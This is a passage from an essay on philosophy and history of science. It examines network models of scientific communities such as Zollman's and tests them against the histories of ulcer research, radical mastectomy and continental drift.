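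Zollman's more elaborate 2010 version of the model let the scientists consider any success rate and made some more stubborn than others. Each scientist began with an imaginary record of past successes and failures, and the longer the record, the more new evidence it took to change her mind. Zollman varied the maximum length of this record in networks of seven scientists. When the maximum was small, the cycle did best, as before. When records could include up to about 3,000 successes and 3,000 failures, the three networks did about equally well. With still higher maximums, the order reversed. The complete network became the most reliable because stubborn scientists no longer gave up after a bad run and could use everyone's data. The cycle became the worst because scientists who were both stubborn and poorly informed often had not reached agreement after 10,000 rounds.

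Sparse communication and stubbornness therefore both preserve what Zollman called transient diversity, a period in which a community tests rival theories long enough to judge them before it agrees. Either can help, but together they make the diversity last too long.

Gabriel and O'Connor found a similar benefit from confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. In their version, a scientist who receives a colleague's result calculates the probability $\lambda$ that it would occur if her own beliefs were right. She then accepts the result with probability $\lambda^t$, where $t$ measures her intolerance. She accepts a result she considered only 5 percent likely 22 percent of the time when $t$ is 0.5, and 5 percent of the time when $t$ is 1. She never rejects her own data. Groups with this bias agreed on the better option more often than unbiased groups,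 though always more slowly.

Confirmation bias helps a group only if its members still accept some contrary evidence. When Gabriel and O'Connor had simulated scientists ignore every result whose probability, given their current beliefs, fell below a fixed cut-off, groups split into camps that favoured different options and could no longer influence each other. With a high enough cut-off, fewer scientists ended up with the right belief. *Confirmation Bias and Group Leaning* (2026), by the same authors, repeats the warning that people too resistant to contrary evidence cannot abandon bad beliefs.

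### How far the result carries

Several philosophers took these models to suggest that limited communication or some dogmatism could be good for science. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) quote them in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* and test how much Zollman's result depends on the numbers he chose. They ran at least 10,000 simulations for each combination of settings and compared the cycle with the complete network.

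Most of the cycle's advantage disappeared when the problem was slightly easier. With ten scientists and 1,000 trials a round, the advantage was under two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51 percent of the time, and zero from 52.5 percent upwards. Misleading results are rarer on easier problems, so a community needs less protection from them. When the better option succeeds 50.1 percent of the time, as in Zollman's model, it produces fewer than 500 successes in about 46 percent of batches of 1,000 trials. That falls to about 25 percent of batches when the success rate is 51 percent, and about 5 percent when it is 52.5 percent.

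Larger communities also had less to gain from sparse communication. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better option in 99.12 percent of simulations and the cycle found it in all of them, but the complete network took 20 rounds on average and the cycle took 1,977. A community using the cycle would take about a hundred times as long to avoid an error that happens in less than one percent of runs and loses only one success per thousand attempts.

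Small batches have the opposite effect, since they are more often misleading. That is why the ring did so well in the example with three patients each, even though the new drug was much better than the old one. Rosenstock and colleagues accept that sparse networks can help when there are few researchers, little data and options that are hard to tell apart. But they point out that it sounds odd to advise scientists who are short of good data to share less of it. They would rather have researchers who keep investigating both theories, or require more data to settle a question. They made the point more strongly in their 2016 preprint, where they called reducing connections "a robustly poor recommendation".

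How scientists choose what to test matters at least as much as the network. Kummerfeld and Zollman simulated scientists who usually took the option with the best record but sometimes tried the other one. The cycle did better when the scientists explored little, and the complete network did better when they explored a lot. Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the comparison with exploration rates of 5 and 35 percent, and found that both advantages shrank as the better option became easier to recognise. Individual scientists may still explore too little, since only the explorer risks a worse result while everyone learns from it.

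*The Mix Matters*, by Justin, Šešelja and colleagues, reaches a related conclusion about disagreement. Many philosophers think that a scientist who disagrees with an equally competent colleague should become less confident, but critics reply that this would eliminate useful diversity. In the paper's simulations, standing firm was better only when scientists always tested the hypothesis they thought most likely to succeed. When scientists were willing to explore, giving ground to their colleagues did the group no harm. The result illustrates the distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Zollman's scientists need stubborn beliefs because they have no other motive for testing the less promising option. If some of them would test it anyway, everyone could believe whatever the shared evidence supports.

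New variations on the model keep appearing, but they don't yield a general rule about communication. In *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023), simulated communities whose members discounted their neighbours' evidence took longer to reach the truth. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) drop the slot machines and model scientists who hold rival theories side by side. They find that a change of theory spreads much more when the scientists tell each other which theory they favour than when they share each theory's predictions. Huang, in *Landscapes and Bandits*, argues that bandit models and simulated searches of a landscape belong in one framework. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, surveys the field and concludes that whether more connections are good or bad depends on what the community is trying to learn.

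### Ulcer research before Palmer

If Palmer's paper ended the study of bacteria and ulcers, people must have been studying them shortly before. Radomski and colleagues looked for that research by searching PubMed, the main catalogue of medical literature, for English-language papers from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of peptic ulcers. They found 184, obtained 163 and discarded one that PubMed had mislabelled. They then searched the remaining 162 for fragments such as "bacter" and "spiroch" (from "spirochete", a kind of spiral bacterium), and read each passage that contained one.

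Only four of the 162 papers mention bacteria as a possible cause of ulcers. One of them, by Barber and Franklin (1946), takes the idea seriously, and the other three include bacteria among several possible causes. None of the 162 contains the string "spiroch", while 145 contain "acid". On average, "acid" appears about 15 times per paper and "bacter" 0.4 times.

The figure for acid is less informative than the four papers, because a paper on the stomach will probably mention acid whatever its author thinks causes ulcers. A wider search gave a similar result. Of 2,579 PubMed records on peptic ulcers from the same years, ten also matched "bacter", and most of those were about something other than bacteria causing ulcers, such as infections after an ulcer had burst.

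Radomski and colleagues describe the search's limits. It covers only English-language papers, mostly American, and may have missed some because the catalogue's indexing is partly automatic. Too few citation records survive from the period to show how many researchers cited Palmer. A count of publications also cannot show whether anyone was refused funding to study bacteria. Still, if research had been active enough for Palmer's 1954 paper to end it, the search should have found more than four publications from the previous decade. Palmer may have reassured people who had already lost interest in the bacterial hypothesis.

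### Why researchers had moved on

The bacterial hypothesis lost support partly because bacteriologists had blamed the wrong bacteria. In 1907 and 1908 Fenton Turck blamed *Bacillus coli*, but others could not reproduce the findings. Edward Rosenow then argued that streptococci caused ulcers after spreading through the blood from infected teeth, tonsils or sinuses. Rosenow's work was influential, but later researchers who used the same technique could not repeat the results either. The recommended treatment was surgery to remove the sources of infection, which was dangerous and could never remove them all. People with such infections were also often healthy. By 1940 Rosenow's theory had lost credibility. Researchers who did find bacteria in diseased stomachs usually assumed that they had arrived after the ulcer formed.

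Meanwhile, the acid hypothesis led to treatments. "No acid, no ulcer" had been a popular slogan since 1910, and the surgeon Lester Dragstedt showed that strong acid alone could produce ulcers. In 1943 he and a colleague introduced vagotomy, an operation that cuts the nerve controlling acid secretion. It seemed to work, and it remained the most reliable treatment, with comparatively few side effects, until the late 1970s. In the wider PubMed search, 234 records on peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953 also mention vagotomy.

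The idea that stress caused ulcers also drew attention away from bacteria. In the 1930s the psychoanalyst Franz Alexander attributed ulcers to suppressed wishes, such as a wish to be fed, and two British doctors proposed that a particular type of person got them. Ulcers then rose sharply among soldiers in the Second World War, although on the Eastern Front men at the front line developed fewer than those further back in the supply line. By the early 1950s many doctors believed that acid was essential to ulcers and that personality, emotional strain and heredity contributed. A 1950 theory of this kind did not include bacteria.

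Researchers had many partial explanations, which they could combine, and one of them had produced an operation that helped patients. A choice between two slot machines is therefore a poor picture of their situation. In landscape terms, they could keep improving what they had, by refining the surgery or adding another contributing cause to their explanation, without ever moving towards the idea of an infection.

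### Whether the bacterial hypothesis deserved more work

Šešelja and Straßer argue that the bacterial hypothesis was worth pursuing even after Palmer's study, though it was unpopular for understandable reasons. They ask whether its supporters could answer the objections and had useful work to do next, not whether doctors in the 1950s should have believed it.

They answer yes to both questions. In 1940 Stone Freedberg and Louis Barron reported spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and stressed that researchers needed a silver stain to find them. Palmer cited their paper but used hematoxylin and eosin. In Palmer's defence, doctors then used silver stains mainly on nerve tissue, and Freedberg and Barron's study was small and inconclusive. But a negative result from a method that others have already called unsuitable is weak evidence, however many patients it covers. The obvious next step was to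 repeat Palmer's study with a silver stain, which required no new technology and no belief in the bacterial hypothesis.

Radomski, Šešelja and colleagues leave open why almost nobody took that step. The 1940 paper is easy to pick out now that we know it was right, but a doctor in 1950 would have had to notice it among failed claims about coli and streptococci, at a time when surgery was going well. So the case for more work supports a modest effort by a few people rather than a change of direction by the field.

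### What the model can still claim

Radomski and colleagues say that a historical example of Zollman's effect must meet two conditions. A community must pursue a good hypothesis and then abandon it, and it must abandon it mainly because misleading results spread widely, not because of dogmatism or bias. They think such cases are rare, since researchers who disagree about a striking result usually end up in a controversy, and both sides keep working. Among the well-known hypotheses that scientists wrongly neglected, such as Mendel's genetics and continental drift, only the bacterial hypothesis of ulcers had seemed to meet both conditions. If Radomski and colleagues are right about the 1940s, the ulcer case does not meet them either, at least if the abandonment is attributed to Palmer's paper.

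They add that the received story was never very plausible, because the more people read a flawed study, the more likely somebody is to notice the flaw. The scientists in Zollman's model cannot notice flaws. Their misleading evidence comes from bad luck in honest trials, and more trials of the same kind would correct it. Palmer's evidence was misleading because of the stain, so examining another thousand patients in the same way would have misled people just as badly. Correcting the error required somebody to pass on Freedberg and Barron's warning and act on it. Šešelja and Straßer therefore draw the opposite lesson from Zollman's, that too little information was moving between researchers, although they say this needs further study. Lykoudis's case also fits their reading. He was a doctor who kept testing the neglected treatment, but his results never reached the people who could have checked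 them.

The ulcer case also looks too easy for the model, in which sparse networks help when two options are hard to tell apart. By the late 1970s doctors knew that controlling acid did not cure ulcers, which came back when treatment stopped. Antibiotics could cure them, so a fair trial would not have needed thousands of rounds. The hard part was thinking to run one and finding the right organism.

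None of this refutes the mathematical result that a community whose members test only the theory they accept can settle on the worse one through bad luck. Ulcer researchers did go for decades without seriously testing the bacterial hypothesis. Radomski and colleagues allow that models like Zollman's can reveal possible mechanisms, but they want evidence from real communities before anyone uses the models to advise scientists to communicate less.

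Nobody has established when researchers lost interest in a bacterial cause of ulcers. Interest may have declined slowly from the late nineteenth century, collapsed before the 1940s, or never spread beyond a fringe. The right way to help the field would have depended on which of these happened. If many researchers once pursued the idea, it might have survived had more of them been stubborn. Otherwise, there was no diversity to preserve, and someone would have had to fund the work to get it started.

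## Radical mastectomy and a model of how professions reproduce a theory

Hardly anyone in the 1950s thought of repeating Palmer's search for stomach bacteria with a better stain, but breast cancer surgeons of the period had reason to doubt their standard operation, radical mastectomy. Some of their colleagues had compared it with smaller operations, found no sign that it saved more lives, and published the results. Most American surgeons kept performing radical mastectomies, and some tried to obstruct a proper trial. Akerlof and Michaillat use the episode to illustrate their model, in which a profession can keep reproducing a worse theory because its senior members choose their successors.

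### Two theories of how breast cancer spreads

In 1894 William Halsted, a surgeon at Johns Hopkins University, described the radical mastectomy, an operation that removes the breast, the chest muscles under it and the lymph nodes of the armpit. Halsted thought that breast cancer starts in one place and spreads outward, first to the nearest lymph nodes and only later to other organs. If so, a surgeon who cuts widely enough and early enough can remove the whole disease.

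The operation disfigured women and often left them with a badly swollen arm, but it was very good at keeping the cancer from returning at the original site. Mann (2025), in *ASBrS Keynote Address*, reports that the cancer returned there in 9 percent of the patients Halsted described in 1907, compared with 50 to 70 percent at leading European hospitals. Many women then saw a surgeon only when the tumour filled the breast, so this was a real advance, though the lower recurrence rate did not show that they lived longer.

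By the 1970s Bernard Fisher, a surgeon at the University of Pittsburgh, had developed the rival theory that breast cancer is often systemic, meaning that it has already spread through the body by the time of diagnosis. He had observed that cancer cells enter the blood early, probably before a doctor can find the tumour. If the theory is right, a woman's survival depends mostly on the cells that have already escaped, and a larger operation on the chest has little effect on them.

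The theories disagree about what happens if a surgeon leaves cancerous lymph nodes in place. According to Halsted, cancer will spread from them to the rest of the body and more patients will die. According to Fisher, the nodes are a sign that the cancer can spread, and removing them should hardly change how long patients live.

### What surgeons knew before the trial

In January 1955, George Crile Jr., a surgeon at the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio, began comparing two operations for breast cancer. He did mainly simple mastectomies, which remove the breast but leave the chest muscles, while his colleagues continued to do radical ones. Crile recalls in *Treatment of cancer of the breast* (1971) that the comparison lasted only three years, because by 1958 his colleagues had also switched to the simpler operations. He published early results in 1961, which Akerlof and Michaillat describe as matched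 statistics showing that the radical operation did not reduce deaths.

"Matched" makes the comparison sound stronger than it was. Crile usually chose women whose nodes seemed free of cancer, so his patients probably had a better outlook to begin with. He acknowledged that the study was not randomized and that the numbers were small. *Surgery for Breast Cancer*, a study by Schachter and Neuhauser for the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reports that 48 percent of the 69 women who had the simple operation survived ten years, compared with 34 percent of the 62 who had the radical one. If the operations were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Crile's results were not strong enough to settle the question, but they were a good reason to run a randomized trial.

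Randomized trials had begun in Europe. Between 1951 and 1957, doctors in Copenhagen assigned 666 women either to an operation larger than Halsted's or to simple mastectomy with radiotherapy. After ten years, 42 percent of the first group and 44 percent of the second were alive, though the published results left out more than a third of the women. A London trial with 370 patients then compared radical mastectomy with removing only the tumour and giving radiotherapy. It found no overall difference in survival, but women whose armpit nodes seemed to contain cancer did better with radical mastectomy.

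Surgeons who favoured Halsted's operation could also point to a study in which 70 percent of radical mastectomy patients survived ten years, compared with 39 percent of simple mastectomy patients. According to *Surgery for Breast Cancer*, critics replied that the simple mastectomy patients came from another city and an earlier period, when cancers were much larger at diagnosis. A fair-minded surgeon in the mid-1960s could therefore have kept doing radical mastectomies, though not with much confidence. In 1968, radical mastectomies still made up 86 percent of breast cancer operations in the United States.

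### The trial that surgeons resisted

A large American trial did not begin until ten years after Crile's paper. The Atlantic's *Bernard Fisher’s Battle Against the Radical Mastectomy* (2013) recounts that some surgeons accused Fisher and Crile of potentially "murdering" the women who would get smaller operations. The editor of the American Cancer Society's journal called using randomized trials to choose patients' operations "scientific Russian roulette". Once the trial was under way, surgeons across the country urged their patients not to enrol (Hektoen International, 2018), and it took far longer than expected.

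Some of this pressure affected surgeons' careers. Crile writes that in some American hospitals a surgeon who did a simple mastectomy had to justify it or risk losing the right to operate there. Jerome Urban, a prominent cancer surgeon in New York, said, "Lesser surgery is done by lesser surgeons", according to Cancer History Project's *Surgeons, Women, Cancer And The Battles Of The Breast*. Crile also thought that surgeons' fees, which rose with the complexity of the operation, contributed to this pressure.

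Defenders of the radical operation thought that the evidence was on their side. Anglem's article on the operation, *Management of Breast Cancer* (1974), opens with the puzzle of how an idea can spread against most of the evidence. It uses the example of Trofim Lysenko, the Soviet agronomist who rejected Mendel's genetics, apparently to criticize the smaller operations. A surgeon who believed that the smaller operations killed patients had an ethical reason not to assign treatment at random. But the trial would test that belief, and the European results had already made it doubtful.

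The trial, NSABP B-04, began in 1971 and enrolled 1,665 women. The 1,079 whose armpit nodes felt normal had a radical mastectomy, removal of the breast followed by radiotherapy, or removal of the breast alone, with a later operation on the nodes only if cancer appeared there. The 586 whose nodes seemed to contain cancer had one of the first two treatments. *Twenty-five-year follow-up of a randomized trial comparing radical mastectomy, total mastectomy* (2002) reports each group's risk of death as a ratio to that of the women who had the radical operation, so a ratio above 1 favours the radical operation.

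| Nodes at the start | Treatment compared with radical mastectomy | Risk of death (ratio) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seemed normal | Breast removal and radiotherapy | 1.08 | 0.91 to 1.28 |
| Seemed normal | Breast removal alone | 1.03 | 0.87 to 1.23 |
| Seemed cancerous | Breast removal and radiotherapy | 1.06 | 0.89 to 1.27 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, although the trial cannot rule out a benefit of a few percentage points from the larger operation. The result for breast removal alone counts most against Halsted's theory. *Progress in Local Treatment of Breast Cancer* notes that among women whose nodes had seemed free of cancer, surgeons found it in the nodes of about 40 percent of those who had a radical mastectomy. Because the trial assigned treatments at random, a similar share of the women whose nodes were left in place must have had cancer there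 too. It became visible later in fewer than half of those cases, and the women who had only the breast removed lived about as long as the others.

### How senior members can reproduce a worse theory

In Akerlof and Michaillat's model, one of two theories is better, but nobody knows which. Let $\sigma$ be the share of senior scientists who hold the better theory. All senior scientists train students at the same rate $\lambda$ and retire at the same rate $\delta$, and students keep their teacher's theory for life. A randomly drawn senior scientist decides whether each student gets a permanent post. Students who fail leave the field.

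Work based on the better theory is better on average, but the quality of any one person's work also depends on luck and skill, so even an unbiased evaluator turns down some candidates who hold the better theory. The probability of turning down such a candidate is $\alpha$, which Akerlof and Michaillat call the field's significance. The probability of turning down a candidate who holds the worse theory is the field's power, $1-\beta$, so $\beta$ is the probability that this candidate gets the post. Power is higher than significance, and the gap between them measures how well the field can tell the theories apart.

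Evaluators also favour their own side by a fraction $\varepsilon$. A candidate who holds the better theory faces rejection with probability $(1-\varepsilon)\alpha$ from an evaluator who agrees with her and $(1+\varepsilon)\alpha$ from one who doesn't. A candidate who holds the worse theory gets the post with probability $(1+\varepsilon)\beta$ from an evaluator on the same side and $(1-\varepsilon)\beta$ from one on the other. Averaging over the evaluators a candidate might meet multiplies both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by the same factor:

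$$k = \sigma(1-\varepsilon) + (1-\sigma)(1+\varepsilon) = 1+\varepsilon-2\varepsilon\sigma$$

The number of senior scientists who hold the better theory then grows at the rate $\lambda(1-\alpha k)-\delta$, and the number who hold the worse one at $\lambda\beta k-\delta$. The better theory gains ground when its growth rate is the higher of the two. Retirement affects both sides equally and cancels out, so the share changes according to

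$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = \lambda\,\sigma(1-\sigma)\,\bigl[\,1-(\alpha+\beta)k\,\bigr]$$

The sign of the bracket decides the direction. Setting it to zero gives the threshold share:

$$\sigma^* = \frac{1}{2}\left[1-\frac{1-(\alpha+\beta)}{(\alpha+\beta)\,\varepsilon}\right]$$

Below this share the better theory dies out, and above it the better theory takes over.

Take a field with significance 0.3, power 0.4 and bias 0.2. Unbiased evaluators would promote 70 percent of the candidates who hold the better theory and 60 percent of the others. With bias, the chances depend on who is doing the judging:

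| Share of seniors who hold the better theory | Better-theory candidates promoted | Worse-theory candidates promoted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64% | 72% |
| 10% | 65% | 70% |
| 22% | 67% | 67% |
| 50% | 70% | 60% |
| 100% | 76% | 48% |

The threshold is 22 percent of senior posts. If the better theory starts with 10 percent, its candidates lose out despite doing better work on average, because nine in ten evaluators hold the other theory. Each lost post slightly lowers the next candidate's chances. If evaluators could not tell which theory's candidates did better work, the threshold would be 50 percent, however small their bias toward their own theory.

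Raising power to 0.5 lets 64 percent of the better theory's candidates through, compared with 60 percent of the worse theory's, even when almost every evaluator holds the worse theory. The better theory therefore wins from any starting share. In general, the threshold disappears when power is at least $\alpha+\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is 0.47 here.

The economist Milton Friedman argued that a shortage of experimental evidence slows the removal of false theories but does not prevent it. In this model, that is true only if evaluators are unbiased or power is high enough. Akerlof and Michaillat report that their conclusion still holds if committees make the decisions, or if the better theory's supporters are more biased than their opponents or train more students.

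### Evidence that plays no part in promotion

Power can be low because nobody has a good test, as in the heliocentric case. Akerlof and Michaillat argue that in medicine it was low because doctors did not use the available tests when deciding whom to admit. Trainees became breast surgeons by showing they could perform a radical mastectomy, so Crile's findings had no bearing on their careers. This is plausible, but Akerlof and Michaillat give no figures on how surgeons who favoured smaller operations fared in promotion.

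Their other medical case is bloodletting. In the 1830s the Paris doctor Pierre-Charles-Alexandre Louis compared pneumonia patients bled in the first four days of illness with similar patients bled later, and found a death rate 76 percent higher among those bled early. In the 1860s an Edinburgh doctor named Bennett reported no deaths among 105 pneumonia patients treated without bleeding, whereas more than a third had died when bleeding was standard. Neither comparison was randomized, and Louis had no group that went unbled, but together the results should have prompted more tests. A leading medical textbook still recommended leeches or cupping for robust patients in 1909, and its later editions did so until at least 1942. The historian John Harley Warner found that nineteenth-century doctors saw it as a failure of duty to give up a treatment they trusted "on account of somebody else's numbers".

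### Surgeons who changed their minds

Akerlof and Michaillat's model assumes that senior scientists never change sides, an assumption they take from Kuhn's remark that new theories win by recruiting the young. But surgeons did change sides. Crile's colleagues gave up the radical operation within three years of watching the alternative. *Surgery for Breast Cancer* cites polls of New Jersey surgeons in which the share who preferred the radical operation fell from 83 percent in 1971 to 37 percent in 1977.

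The model cannot explain how surgeons dropped the radical mastectomy, because it cannot produce a change that fast. If each senior scientist puts forward one candidate every ten years, and evaluators reject every candidate who holds the worse theory, an evenly divided field with significance 0.3 would still shift by less than two percentage points a year. In a profession of constant size whose members never switch, more than half of the radical surgeons would have had to leave within six years to produce the New Jersey figures. The model may still describe how surgeons kept the old operation for decades.

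Most of the New Jersey surgeons moved only slightly away from Halsted's operation. By 1977, 60 percent favoured the modified radical mastectomy, which spares at least the larger chest muscle but still removes the armpit nodes. In 1979 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended a muscle-sparing operation of this kind as the standard. Surgeons could therefore give up part of Halsted's practice while keeping his view of the nodes.

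The sequence also shows that surgery stayed stuck because there was no large trial and because the community penalised people for departing from the standard. Surgeons had no valley of worse results to cross, since sparing the muscles did not reduce survival, as far as anyone could tell, and left the patient better off. They could have moved from Halsted's operation to a much smaller one by changing one thing at a time. This makes the case a better example of entrenchment than either the ulcer case or the delay after Copernicus. Bland (1981), in *The Halsted Mastectomy*, traces the attachment to the operation back to the 1890s, when it put American surgeons ahead of general practitioners at home and German surgeons abroad.

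The assumption that there are only two theories is also a problem. Mann argues that Fisher's theory has become a bias. Fisher developed it before screening existed, when doctors found cancers by their symptoms, but surgeons now apply it to tiny tumours that only a scan can detect. Mann thinks many of these are still confined to the breast, as Halsted would have expected. In Mann's trial, 201 women with small, low-risk cancers and no others visible on MRI skipped radiotherapy after surgery, and about 1 percent had a recurrence in the breast within five years. Mann also notes that omitting radiotherapy after breast-conserving surgery eventually reduced survival in an earlier trial, so local treatment matters more than a strict reading of Fisher suggests. Fisher's theory was better than Halsted's for the question surgeons faced in 1971, but it may not be better for every patient.

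### Where the first supporters come from

Akerlof and Michaillat also don't explain the new theory's initial share, the most important number in their model. In the worked example, the theory dies out if it starts at 20 percent and wins if it starts at 25 percent. Under the model's rule that nobody switches theories, a new theory could never gain its first senior supporters, so Akerlof and Michaillat assume that a few people switch to it at the start.

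Sterman and Wittenberg (1993), in *Self-Organization, Competition, and Succession in the Dynamics of Scientific Revolution*, simulated this early stage. Each new theory starts with five supporters and a hidden potential $C$, which sets how much it can explain before it runs into trouble. The difficulty of its next puzzle is the number of puzzles already solved divided by $C$. Scientists gain confidence as they solve puzzles and lose it as unsolved ones pile up. They can switch theories, and tend to join those with many confident supporters. New theories appear by chance, more often when the dominant one is in trouble.

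In 57 runs of 2,000 simulated years, 350 of the 1,026 theories in the sample became dominant. Potential had no statistically significant effect on which ones did. Sterman and Wittenberg fitted an equation for a theory's chance of success. When scientists' confidence in the dominant theory is at the midpoint, where they are most unsure of it, a new theory with no other newcomers to compete with has an 86 percent chance of taking over if its potential is close to zero and a 91 percent chance if its potential is the highest allowed. At the same level of confidence, a theory of average potential has an 89 percent chance with no other newcomers, 65 percent with one and 5 percent with two.

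In one run, two theories appeared four years apart during the same crisis. The later one had 13 percent more potential, and for a few years the two had equal numbers of supporters. But supporters of the earlier theory had used their head start to solve more puzzles, which made them slightly more confident, and their theory took over the field.

This result follows partly from the simulation's assumptions. When a theory has solved few puzzles, the next one is easy whatever the theory's potential, so good and poor theories look alike when scientists choose between them. That may be realistic for some young theories, but it doesn't fit breast surgery, where Crile could see within a few years that his patients were not dying faster. Potential did matter later, because dominant theories with more of it generally lasted longer. Every theory in the simulation eventually exhausts its potential and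 collapses, so a worse theory can become dominant but not permanently. Wittenberg and Sterman (1999) reached the same conclusions in the published version, *Path Dependence, Competition, and Succession in the Dynamics of Scientific Revolution*.

### When conformity helps

Scientists who can switch sides may also want to agree with their colleagues. William Brock and Steven Durlauf, in *A formal model of theory choice in science* (1999), which Akerlof and Michaillat cite, analysed such a community and concluded that conformity need not stop progress. A small invented example shows why. Suppose that each scientist adds up the evidence for the better theory, the pull of colleagues and a personal leaning, and adopts the theory if the total is positive. Leanings are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the evidence is worth $e$, and the pull of colleagues is $c(2\sigma-1)$, which is negative when most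 of them hold the worse theory. The share who adopt the better theory is then

$$\sigma_{\text{next}} = \frac{1+e+c(2\sigma-1)}{2}$$

with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1.

If $e$ is 0.2 and nobody cares what colleagues think ($c=0$), 60 percent adopt the better theory. With a moderate pull, $c=0.5$, the share rises to 70 percent, even if it starts at 10 percent, because the people whom the evidence convinces draw in others. Conformity works against the better theory only when it is stronger than the differences between individuals. At $c=1.5$ there is again a threshold, at 30 percent, and the better theory disappears if it starts at 10 percent. If $e$ rises to 0.6 while $c$ stays at 1.5, the threshold vanishes and everyone eventually adopts the better theory, whatever its starting share.

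Surgeons who valued agreement could therefore have abandoned the radical operation quickly once strong evidence arrived. Their efforts to keep patients out of the trial did more harm than their attachment to the operation, because those efforts delayed the evidence that could have changed their colleagues' minds.

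## Continental drift, 1912 to 1968

Breast surgeons could compare their operations directly, but they were slow to do so, partly because many of them resisted it. Geologists had no equally direct test of whether continents move until the 1950s and 1960s, when researchers learned to read the magnetism of old rocks and of the ocean floor. Until then most geologists, especially in the United States, rejected an idea that turned out to be largely right. Some also ridiculed it as not worth anyone's time, and the lack of a test is a weaker excuse for that.

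### Wegener's evidence

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass, Pangaea, and had since drifted apart. The Geological Society of London's *100 years of mobilism* dates the idea to Christmas 1910, when he noticed in an atlas that the coast of Brazil fits the coast of West Africa. Others had seen the match before him, including Francis Bacon in 1620. Wegener then looked for other signs that the two coasts had once been joined, and published a book on the subject in 1915.

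Šešelja's thesis, *Epistemic Evaluation in the Context of Pursuit*, sets out the main evidence for continental drift in a chapter based on a paper with the philosopher Erik Weber. Similar fossils are found on both sides of an ocean, as are some kinds of earthworm and snail that could hardly have crossed it. Coal fields and mountain belts seem to break off at one coast and resume at the other, and a sequence of rocks in India is nearly identical to one in southern Africa. Ancient ice sheets also left deposits in South America, South Africa, Australia and India. If the continents were once joined, that ice formed a single cap around the South Pole, whereas if they never moved, it was scattered over much of the southern hemisphere and reached India, north of the equator, while other regions stayed warm.

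The established theories explained these facts poorly. According to the contraction theory, popular in Europe, the Earth wrinkles as it cools, and land that once linked the continents has collapsed into the sea. Oreskes's *Continental Drift* describes how this theory failed in the early twentieth century. Gravity surveys showed that continents float on denser rock (isostasy), so they could not sink to become ocean floor. Physicists also found that radioactivity heats the Earth from within. Many American geologists held instead that continents and oceans had always been where they are, which left the shared fossils unexplained.

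### What was wrong with the theory

Wegener pictured the continents as blocks of light rock pushing through the denser rock of the ocean floor, somewhat as icebergs move through water. He suggested two forces that might drive them, a slight push towards the equator from the Earth's rotation and the tidal pull of the Sun and Moon. Both forces exist, but moving continents would take a force nearly a million times stronger. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys also objected that earthquake waves pass through the Earth's interior as they would through a rigid solid. Wegener reasonably replied that rock may be rigid under a sudden shock and still flow under slow, steady pressure. Scandinavia was still rising after the weight of its ice sheet had gone, so the rock beneath it evidently did flow.

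Wegener also hoped to prove his theory by measuring the movement. Expeditions had recorded the longitude of Sabine Island, off East Greenland, in 1823, 1870 and 1906. According to *Wegener Theory*, a newspaper article of 1934, he concluded from these figures that Greenland was moving west by about 30 metres a year. He also estimated that Greenland and Scandinavia were separating at 11 metres a year, though he admitted that the measurements were not accurate. The University of Saskatchewan's *Alfred Wegener's Arguments for Plate Tectonics* gives the true rate as about 2.5 centimetres a year, so his figures were about 1,200 and 440 times too high. Between 1823 and 1906 Greenland had moved only about two metres, far too little to detect by comparing old longitudes. Tycho had the same problem with parallax, which was real but much too small for his instruments to detect.

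### The reception

Reviewers attacked Wegener's way of arguing as well as his conclusions. In 1922 Philip Lake complained that Wegener "is not seeking the truth; he is advocating a cause". INCOIS, an ocean research centre in India, quotes the remark in *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift*, its collection of reactions from the period.

In 1926 the American Association of Petroleum Geologists held a symposium on drift in New York. The palaeontologist Charles Schuchert conceded that the geological similarities across the Atlantic were well known, but he thought it wrong for "a stranger to the facts he handles" to generalise from them. Historians often treat this meeting as the moment when American geologists turned against drift. Newman's *American Intransigence* (1995) disputes this, arguing that Americans had already discussed the theory at length and that the volume published in 1928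 as the symposium's papers did more damage than the meeting. Newman blames a few leading geologists who ignored foreign opinion, and dates the final blow to 1932, when Schuchert and Bailey Willis published coordinated articles against drift.

Schuchert and Willis explained the shared fossils by narrow strips of land, like the isthmus of Panama, that had risen between continents and later sunk. As Oreskes points out, the only evidence for most of these strips was the fossils they were meant to explain. Americans widely accepted them, although they had criticised Wegener for fitting facts to a theory. This double standard is better evidence of entrenchment than the insults. Willis was still calling drift "a fairytale" in 1944 (quoted in O'Hara, *Continental Drift*, 2018).

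### Who kept the idea alive

In the late 1920s the British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed a much better mechanism. Radioactive heat would make the rock beneath the crust circulate slowly, rising in some places, spreading sideways and sinking in others. Where a current rose under a continent and divided, it would carry the two halves apart, and new ocean floor would form between them, so the continents would not have to force their way through anything. Holmes had no detailed calculations and called his proposal only a "working hypothesis of unusual promise". Even Jeffreys agreed that it made drift physically possible, though he still thought drift very unlikely.

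The American geologist Frederick Wright saw that continental drift made a testable prediction, and in 1923 the Carnegie Institution of Washington paid for Alexander du Toit, a leading expert on South African geology, to do fieldwork along the coast of South America. Du Toit found that rocks on opposite sides of the Atlantic were often more alike than rocks in different places on the same continent. He concluded that the coasts had once been no more than 400 to 800 kilometres apart. He published his book *Our Wandering Continents* in 1937.

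Drift also had supporters in Australia. The oil geologist Arthur Wade used it to explain the structure of New Guinea and thought it could help locate oilfields. The zoologist Launcelot Harrison considered it the only remaining explanation of how southern animals had spread, once geophysicists had ruled out sunken land.

### Why Americans were more hostile

Oreskes says it is false that geologists rejected continental drift because nobody could say what moved the continents, which is the usual explanation. She says several people proposed mechanisms and many geologists read Holmes's papers. She gives three other reasons for the strength of American opposition.

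American geologists prided themselves on the "method of multiple working hypotheses", in which a researcher collects observations and weighs several explanations against them. To them, Wegener seemed to have started with his theory and then looked for support. They were also committed to using the present to interpret the past. For example, they inferred a tropical climate from tropical fossils, and such inferences might be unreliable if continents had moved.

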